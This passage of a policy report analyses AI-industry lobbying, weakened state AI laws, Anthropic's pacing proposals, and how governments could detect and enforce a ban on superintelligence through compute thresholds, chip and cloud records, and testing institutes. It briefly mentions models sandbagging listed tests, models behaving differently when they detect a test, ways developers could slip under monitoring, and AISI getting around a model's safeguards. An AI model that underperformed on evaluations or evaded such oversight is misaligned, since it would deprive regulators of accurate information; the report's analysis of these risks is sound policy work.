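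Even a winning candidate may not support the donors' policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But as few as 41 senators can block a ban in Congress, so the industry can prevent one even if it loses many elections.

### Lobbying in Washington

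AI companies spend much less on lobbying than on elections. From January to September 2026, Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $3.75 million. These totals add the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) to the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

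Reported lobbying totals depend on what each company counts as lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. According to Infobae, Nvidia used a definition from tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying law. By POGO's count, the three spent 61% more than a year earlier.

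American lobbying filings list the bills and subjects a company discussed, but not its position or how much it spent on each. OpenAI reported discussing cyber security tests, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Antitrust protection matters for any slowdown, because companies that agree to delay their products could be sued for collusion. Infobae's account of the filings doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence. The companies may have thought the Sanders and Casar bill too unlikely to pass to be worth fighting.

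### How New York's AI law lost its strongest clause

The RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target, became weaker between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have forbidden the release of some models outright, which few American laws have come close to doing. It was not a ban on superintelligence, because a company could still have built such a model and used it internally.

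Technology trade groups campaigned against the bill, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, said in advertisements that it would lead to job losses. In November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the bill's text with wording from California's Senate Bill 53, which was already due to apply to the companies from January. She then reached an agreement with the sponsors and signed the bill.

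| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The sponsors also won a new state office to oversee developers in the negotiations. But the main changes moved towards what the industry wanted and came after months of lobbying, which is fairly good evidence that the lobbying had an influence.

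Hochul had other reasons to change the bill, so this doesn't prove that lobbying changed it. Matching California's rules made New York's easier for companies to follow, New York governors often negotiate changes before signing, and on 11 December Trump had threatened to sue states over their AI laws. The evidence that election money changed the text is weaker still. Nearly all the spending against Bores came after Hochul had signed the bill, so it would mainly affect legislators who later consider writing similar laws.

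### Brussels and London

Lobbying is more transparent in the European Union than in Britain, because organisations that want meetings with senior EU officials generally have to join a public register and declare what they spend. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, added up the technology industry's entries and found that 733 companies and trade associations declared spending a total of €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. Companies estimate these amounts themselves, and the figures cover privacy, competition and other subjects as well as AI.

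The effects of lobbying are easier to see in delayed rules than in abandoned ones. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. The Digital Omnibus later postponed many duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Lobbying alone doesn't explain the delay, since some governments also wanted one and officials hadn't finished the technical standards that companies needed. The companies haven't needed to fight an EU ban on superintelligence because nobody with the power to propose one has done so.

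Britain has no equivalent record of spending. Its lobbying register covers consultants who lobby for clients, but not a company's own staff. Ministers publish lists of their meetings, but often describe the subject in only a few words. The lists show that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, dined with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March and April 2025. In July Kyle signed an agreement under which OpenAI would explore investing in British data centres, help bring AI into public services and share technical information with AISI.

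The agreement is not legally binding, and nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI asked for anything in return. Still, ministers were seeking investment from the same companies that Kyle had promised to regulate, and his AI bill never appeared. Fear of offending Trump could explain the delay equally well. American-style election spending is unrealistic in Britain, where the law limits an outside group to spending less than £1 million in the run-up to a general election.

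### Influence without open lobbying in China

Chinese companies can't fund a rival candidate or publicly campaign against the government, but officials need their technical knowledge. Engineers from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei help write national standards. Some founders sit in the legislature or its advisory body. Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, is a member of the National People's Congress. Companies can also comment on draft rules or speak privately to ministries that want the industry to grow.

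Companies and scholars criticised the draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI and probably influenced the final version, but the government didn't publish the comments it received. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. The final version in July asked instead for measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and explicitly exempted models that the public couldn't use.

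This influence lasts only while the leadership tolerates it. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within days the regulators stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from going public, and in April 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. If Xi wanted a ban, Chinese companies might influence its definitions, but they would be very unlikely to stop it.

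### What campaigners for a ban spend

Nobody is known to have spent a comparable amount on electing candidates who support a ban. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and Montana Republican Aaron Flint, and another $300,000 for Gomez's opponent. Gomez and Flint both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But the group campaigns for stronger safeguards, not specifically for a ban. A swing to the Democrats probably helped defeat Flint.

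Some campaigners for a ban also have substantial funds. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million, though much of its work is unrelated to a ban. ControlAI, like Leading the Future's non-profit, does not have to name its donors. Its campaign in Britain has produced a draft bill and a sponsor, apparently for far less than the cost of a single contested American primary, but it is still a long way from producing a law.

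### What the companies say they want

Since September 2026, several AI companies have asked for more government control, though none has endorsed a ban. That month, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. This could mean strict federal law, but Leading the Future also wants national rules, because they could override tougher state ones. Brockman's donations are his own, and OpenAI's official position may differ from his.

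Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been the most specific. In June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he began a public argument for stronger regulation than the transparency laws his company had backed. He wanted compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to slow down. Its sequel, on 30 November, proposed five rules for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

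- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would publish serious incidents.
- The government or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies, and officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and regulators could extend the wait.
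- Models would have to meet safety standards that matched their capabilities, and officials could stop the training or use of any that didn't.

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". In the essay, which Common Dreams (2026) quotes, he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Supporters of a ban dispute his safety claim most, and Anthropic's head of alignment research had said in September that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence.

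Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also adopted a 14-day wait, but this is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends requiring by law. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, so it may do little until a law requires more. This is a reason to make the wait compulsory.

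Some employees go further than their employers. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, saying that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported. Employees' objections helped to cost Leading the Future $25 million, so company leaders evidently have to take them seriously.

### Does support for pacing make a ban likelier?

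Amodei's essays could help a ban. When an AI company's chief executive warns that AI may become uncontrollable, legislators can repeat the warning without sounding eccentric. His proposed rules would also create much of what a ban needs, including inspectors inside the companies and officials with the power to stop training. If nobody could show that a superintelligence met the required safety standard, the fifth rule would forbid training it until somebody could. If regulators kept extending the waiting period, they could also stop AI from improving its successors at all.

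Mild limits have led to a ban before. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. The next year governments agreed to halve CFC use, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes. Although AI companies could keep selling today's models, they have no substitute for the superintelligence that some of them are trying to build.

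Tobacco is a precedent for the opposite view. Philip Morris supported federal regulation of cigarettes while most of its competitors opposed it. The law Congress passed in 2009 let regulators restrict what cigarettes contained but did not allow them to ban cigarettes altogether.

In October, Anthropic's representatives quietly offered members of Congress a draft bill, the company's first attempt at a federal AI law. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws and barred every other federal agency from suspending a model's development or use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep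 their full powers unless there was a strong federal law.

Anthropic's draft bill infuriated AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and could prevent stronger regulation later. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, was less critical at first, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and its rules on auditors better in some ways, in remarks quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also said the bill's limits on shutdowns might be defensible, because a president could use shutdowns to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because in June the US government had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. After the criticism, the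 company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Amodei's November proposals are much stronger than that draft, but critics doubt they would be enough. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, said the proposals wouldn't stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators don't know how to tell which models will be dangerous, so companies could continue to act dangerously with official approval. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban again, according to Common Dreams.

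In the next two years, support for pacing is more likely to replace a ban than to lead to one. The leaders of the new Democratic majority want an AI law, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But they need Trump's signature or many Republican votes, and a law that some companies accept has a better chance of getting either. After passing one, Congress might not return to the subject for years. A law that included Amodei's rules on training and allowed stricter state laws would leave a later ban possible and make it easier to enforce, while one like the October draft would block state bans and make federal action harder.

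Bullock now thinks Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes. He suggests testing this by drafting the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

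## Which governments could define, detect and enforce a ban

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, a government would have to decide which systems the ban covers, find out who is training them, test the systems, and stop the work. No government could do all of this today. Britain probably has the best official testers, but they can't compel companies to do anything. The United States could give orders to most of the leading developers, but it has few officials who could check the results. China can close a company within days, though its regulators have more practice testing models for political content than for dangerous abilities.

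### Deciding which systems the ban covers

An inspector needs a test that works before the system is finished. A definition based on outcomes, such as the one in the British draft, is the hardest to turn into a test, because it would be unsafe to let an AI try to defeat the police. Inspectors could test the system in a simulation of government networks, but if it won, the company would argue that the real networks were better defended. A loss would prove little, because the system might have won with more time or better tools.

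Comparing AI with people is easier, since both can attempt the same tasks. But a ban on AI that exceeds humans in most domains needs an official list of domains, and whoever wrote the list would largely decide what was legal. A ban based on written exams would outlaw a system much sooner than a ban based on a list that included running a company or repairing a boiler. A developer that knew which tasks were listed could also train its model to do badly on them.

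Training compute is the simplest test. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and an inspector can check its figures against its electricity bills. Skills such as hacking are harder to judge. Testers can measure them, but somebody has to decide how much skill is too much. Under ControlAI's draft, an improvement counts if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful, and any thresholds ministers set are evidence in court but not proof. Ministers would also have to review the reasoning behind their safety rules at least every six months. That would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would make it harder for developers to know in advance whether they were breaking the law.

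A sensible law would use training compute to decide which companies to inspect and capability tests to decide when to stop them. It would use the outcome-based definition only for the most serious crime.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

The EU's AI Act and, reportedly, the Sanders and Casar bill use a threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, so together they could do 10^19. In practice they might reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10^18 operations a second, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At that rate the company would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If it rented the chips at $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $14 million. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^26, the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

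A company could stay under the threshold by waiting, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how the number of H100s a company would need to train an equally capable model in 29 days would fall from the original 10,000.

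| Time after the law passes | If the compute needed halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5,500 chips | 3,500 chips | 1,900 chips |
| 2 years | 3,000 chips | 1,250 chips | 360 chips |
| 3 years | 1,700 chips | 440 chips | 70 chips |

On the central estimate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train when the law passed would take only an eighth as many two years later, far below the threshold. Something like this has already happened with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 to train V3, which came out in December 2024 and beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

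The table may exaggerate how far this can go. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that many of the gains appear only in large training runs, so small models have improved much more slowly than the usual estimate implies. The estimate also comes from a period when laboratories were free to look for better methods, and a ban on automated AI research might slow that search.

Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more universities and ordinary businesses. The threshold also counts only the computing power used in training, and a model can often do better if it gets more computing power while it works on a problem.

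### Finding out who is training

The largest training runs are hard to hide. The biggest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, so grid companies and planning officials usually know about them long before they open. But 10,000 H100 chips, with servers and cooling, draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 11,000 American homes. That is within the 25-megawatt limit that campaigners want in Ohio. A cluster of 1,250 chips would draw less than 2 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre.

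Chip sales are another source of information. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, so a government with access to their records could learn where most new chips went first. Resales are harder to follow. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was about 140,000, enough for 14 clusters of 10,000 chips each.

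Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who is paying, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report their clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The British draft would make large suppliers send the government regular returns on their biggest customers. But it measures each customer as a share of the supplier's capacity, which is probably a mistake. A customer that rented 10,000 chips from a supplier with two million would have 0.5% of the total and might not appear in the return. Officials could ask for the supplier's full customer register, but they would have to combine registers from several suppliers to catch a developer that had split its order. Suppliers must record only what they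 know about the chips' purpose, and a customer can lie to them. A team in London could also use chips in Iowa, and the chips' owner might argue that it wasn't supplying them in the United Kingdom.

Some of the most important work is hard to detect because researchers usually try new training methods on small models first. A government monitoring electricity use couldn't distinguish an experiment that produced a breakthrough from a student project.

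Further training of an existing model is also cheap. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training its V3 model further and which matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek later reported that this further training took 512 chips and cost $294,000. It used about 5% of the chip time DeepSeek had spent on V3. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A company could therefore do what DeepSeek did to a downloaded model without taking on a developer's duties. Chinese companies are releasing more and more open-weight models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

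Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Google has trained Gemini models across more than one of its data centres, using its own fast connections. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on rented chips on three continents, but used less than 1% of 10^25 operations. So far, only companies with their own networks have shown they can do this at the frontier, and governments already know who those companies are.

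A government would depend on insiders to report work that outsiders can't see. The British draft would give them an anonymous way to report offences and immunity from prosecution if they had acted in good faith. Former employees told the MPs that contracts and money discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Even so, a secret project inside one of the leading companies would be risky, because they employ thousands of people, some of whom have already criticised their employers in public. A small company whose founders all wanted to build superintelligence would be much harder to catch.

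### Testing the models

Britain has shown that a government can test frontier models well. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI.

Tests can easily miss what a model can do. AISI has warned that cheap tests may lead governments to underestimate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An enforcer with a small budget could therefore clear a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a well-funded customer.

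Agents are especially difficult to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. The agent could have made a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to check every step. Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

A ban would require inspectors to test models earlier than AISI usually does now. AISI's agreements give it access before a model goes on sale, when most of the training is over. To prevent superintelligence, inspectors would have to test unfinished models and models that the company never meant to sell. The British draft would allow this by letting inspectors demand access to any AI system.

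### Who can test and who can compel

The institutions differ as much in their powers as in their skills. The table shows their position before any ban.

| Institution | Staff | Money | Access to models | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| America's CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year | Voluntary | None |
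| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | About €9 million for outside testing contracts | Compulsory for models on the EU market | No general power |
| China's internet regulator and ministries | Not published | Not published | Compulsory for models offered to the public | Yes, in practice |
| China's safety institutes | Not published | Not published | By arrangement with companies | None |

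The AI Security Institute's website also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing power. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the £120 million, which should let the institute run more of the expensive tests it recommends. The same budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Britain is paying for more testers and investigators, but it hasn't given either group power over developers.

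In June, according to Westminster Brief, a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, including some that could let people extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models before launch, but AISI had no power to delay their release.

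The MPs' committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, block releases and suspend services. It would be separate from AISI, which would supply the technical evidence. This arrangement works only if the regulator listens to AISI, but it is a good one because companies will probably be more willing to show their weaknesses to testers who can't punish them.

In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, only days after its own testing centre had examined the model. Transformer found that the tests seemed to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and a few business leaders. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the centre. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for stopping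 a company from training a model in the United States.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times the centre's because it also counts part of a government loan. In April the administration removed the centre's new director within days, and his successor lasted a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three senior officials there. The move might give the testers more influence or make it easier for politicians to suppress their findings.

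More money could help. Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law would give it $20 million a year, but he believes it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed it needs more, but pointed out that experts can easily earn more in industry.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than either centre but less experience of testing. Only one of its units deals mainly with AI safety, and in 2025 it sought outside contractors to help assess risks such as loss of control. Unlike Britain and the United States, the EU requires a company planning to sell a model there to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. A company that keeps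 its model for internal research could avoid this requirement.

China's testers and enforcers are separate too. Its counterpart to AISI is a network of universities and research institutes with no authority to close anything. Some of its members are skilled testers. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published tests of leading models for hacking, biological risks and the ability to copy themselves. The ministries have the authority to close things, and because state companies run the grid, they can see where large amounts of electricity go.

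### What each government could enforce in the first year

A ban would be easier to enforce in its first year than in later ones, because only a few companies can train frontier models and they are well known. A government would have to order them to stop, check that they had, and watch for staff who left to continue the work elsewhere.

Britain could give such an order quickly. The draft would take effect three months after it became law. A minister could then suspend a company's work on a reasonable belief that it was likely to break the law and that the work carried a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction, so a minister could stop work even under a vague definition. Unlike the draft's six-month emergency orders, these suspension notices have no maximum length.

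Britain would need longer to build a good inspectorate. The Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and search companies, became law in October 2023, but its first main duties on illegal content applied only from March 2025. The draft would save time by letting ministers give enforcement work to an existing public body. But under the draft, obstructing an inspector carries at most two years in prison, while building superintelligence carries up to life, so an executive hiding forbidden work might prefer to keep the inspectors out. The police would then need a search warrant. Within a year, Britain could probably halt forbidden work that Google DeepMind did openly in London, but it might miss a small team working in secret.

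The United States could stop the most work on superintelligence, if Congress passed a ban and the president wanted to enforce it. Its courts have jurisdiction over most frontier developers and their executives, and it could add FBI investigators and scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories to CAISSI's small staff. Checking whether the companies had obeyed would be harder. In October, the White House's AI task force was still considering how the government could independently verify safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A president who opposed the ban could leave CAISSI as weak as it is now.

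The EU could keep a forbidden model off its market within a year, and its members' police could close a laboratory in Paris or Munich if the law covered research. Most developers are elsewhere, so the EU would have little else to stop. China could halt its companies' known projects in weeks, but its experience with bitcoin miners suggests that some work would resume in secret.

Countries without a testing institute might use another country's. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments, according to the Prime Minister's Office. AISI could help them write a definition or assess a model, but it can't show them models it hasn't seen, and its access depends on the companies and the US government.

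In September, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that AISI was testing the latest models again by 12 October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

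## What a first ban would cost and how much it would change

A ban on superintelligence would generally cost a country more if it had more frontier AI development to stop, and the countries where a ban would cost least have almost none. If cost alone decided which country went first, the first ban would stop no frontier work. But a few countries don't fit this pattern, and there is precedent for a leading producer restricting its own product. The United States, a leading producer of CFC gases, banned them from most spray cans in 1978.

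### What each place has to lose

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there, and about 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China's share at about 11% by electricity use but about 5% by performance, because Chinese chips are less efficient. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

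Europe, including Britain, has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Europe 2031. Britain's part of that is probably small. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the Federal Reserve, reported that the United States added 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024 and Britain only 0.2. France's capacity is growing faster. If Europe 2031's forecasts are right, France will have 37% of Europe's AI computing capacity by 2031, or about 2% of the world's.

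Investment is harder to compare because announced plans cover different periods and mix public with private money. The table therefore also lists actual private investment in the United States in 2025, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute. The figure for California's share of that total comes from The Next Web (2026). Dashes mark missing figures.

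| Place | Share of world AI compute | Frontier developers within legal reach | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Planned: $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data centres alone. Actual: $285.9 billion in 2025 |
| California | – | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Planned: –. Actual: $218 billion in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | – (part of Europe's 5%) | Google DeepMind | Planned: £31 billion from American technology companies and £1 billion of public money for compute |
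| France | – (about 2% forecast for 2031) | None, though Mistral comes closest | Planned: €109 billion, announced by the president in 2025 |
| China | About 10% | Alibaba, DeepSeek and others near the frontier | Planned: about $53 billion over three years by Alibaba alone. National total: – |
| A small state | – (probably near zero) | None | Planned: usually a few hundred million dollars of public money at most |

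The British public money is for the UK government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025. The small-state figure comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security paper that tracks national AI projects. The paper also found that most of these projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, which gives the US government some influence even over countries with nothing to shut down.

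Much of the $285.9 billion pays for products and services that a narrow law would leave legal, so a ban wouldn't cost the United States that much each year. But investors also pay for what they expect companies to build next, so a law that affected no current product could still cut the value of OpenAI or Anthropic. China's companies have less to lose. Epoch AI estimates that the country's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Beijing would mainly be giving up its attempt to catch up with the United States.

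### A rough measure of the effect

Multiplying three numbers gives a simple estimate of what a ban would do directly:

*direct effect = chance of enactment × share of frontier development bound × share not relocated*

The share of the world's frontier development that a ban could be expected to stop is the product of three numbers. The chance of enactment is the probability that the ban passes within a fixed period, such as the next three years. The share bound is the part of the world's frontier development that the law would forbid and the government could reach. The share not relocated is the fraction of that work that would stop instead of moving abroad.

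All the inputs below are invented. They show how the expression works and are not forecasts.

| Invented case | United States | United Kingdom | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% × 75% × 80% = 1.2% | 10% × 8% × 40% = 0.32% | United States |
| The Prime Minister backs a ban | 2% × 75% × 80% = 1.2% | 50% × 8% × 40% = 1.6% | United Kingdom |
| He backs a ban, but more of DeepMind's work moves abroad | 2% × 75% × 80% = 1.2% | 50% × 8% × 20% = 0.8% | United States |
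| The American chance falls | 0.5% × 75% × 80% = 0.3% | 10% × 8% × 40% = 0.32% | United Kingdom, barely |

With the starting inputs, an American ban would stop 60% of frontier development once it became law, and a British ban would stop 3.2%. For a British ban to have the larger expected effect, it would need to be about 19 times as likely to pass as an American one. A gap that large is conceivable, because Burnham has a parliamentary majority and Trump could veto an American ban.

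The inputs also affect one another. A strict law like ControlAI's draft would restrict more work than a narrow one, but it would be harder to pass and would give companies more reason to leave. The expression equals zero for a small state with no developers, however likely that state is to pass a ban. It leaves out any influence on other governments, which is the only argument for a symbolic first ban.

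The expression also measures how much work a ban would stop rather than how much it would reduce the danger. If three laboratories could each build superintelligence and a ban stopped two, the third might still build it. The main benefit would then be a delay, and its length would depend on how far behind the third laboratory was.

### Where the work would go

A country that turned away AI chips would do little to reduce the world's supply. Europe 2031 says manufacturers already make the chips at close to full capacity, regardless of where they are sent, and CNAS (2026) says chip production is limiting how fast AI computing power can grow. If Britain or France refused a data centre, another buyer would probably take the chips.

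People are harder to move than chips. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Google could still offer DeepMind's staff jobs in California, but some would probably stay in London and do other work. So a British ban might stop some of DeepMind's work even if Google wanted to move all of it.

American frontier development would have far fewer places to move. Companies and governments have announced very large sites in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, with a combined capacity of almost 24 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the world capacity Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, compared with a little under 70% for the United States. But a single company wouldn't need all 24 gigawatts, so a determined one could still relocate.

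Washington could make it difficult for a company to move its work abroad. According to Epoch AI, the biggest of the announced sites, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, is a partnership with American companies, so the American government could withhold both the chips and the operators. The government's June order against Anthropic's best models covered every foreign national, even the company's own staff abroad, and led Anthropic to switch the models off worldwide, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026). A ban on development would be a different kind of law, but the government could use the same controls to stop a company from taking its models and chips elsewhere.

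### Britain's researchers and other countries' machines

Britain is an exception because it has important researchers but little of the world's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain's role in AI supercomputing as marginal, but notes that people can use many of these machines remotely. British law could therefore apply to DeepMind's London team even if the team trained its models abroad.

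A British ban would restrict more AI development than statistics on models suggest. Stanford HAI counted one notable British model in 2025, the same number as for France and Canada, against 50 for the United States. Its separate count by company lists the work of DeepMind, which is based in London, under Google.

Most of Britain's planned spending would also still be useful, since universities and hospitals could use the new public computers. But a ban would fit poorly with the UK government's aim of making the country "an AI maker rather than an AI taker", since DeepMind is Britain's most successful AI maker.

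Every frontier developer depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, though none of these countries has a frontier developer of its own. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

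A Dutch ban on building superintelligence in the Netherlands would not bind any of the leading AI developers. The Dutch government could affect nearly all of them, though, if it also allowed ASML to export only to chipmakers whose customers have given up superintelligence. This rule would have to be based on the customer because the same chips also run ordinary services. That is practical because there are few large customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

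A ban in Taiwan could have the fastest effect. AI computing power is growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Europe 2031, so after a year without new chips the world would have less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had. Existing data centres would keep running, and companies could move chips from other work to training. Stopping ASML's deliveries would take longer to have an effect, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they had already bought.

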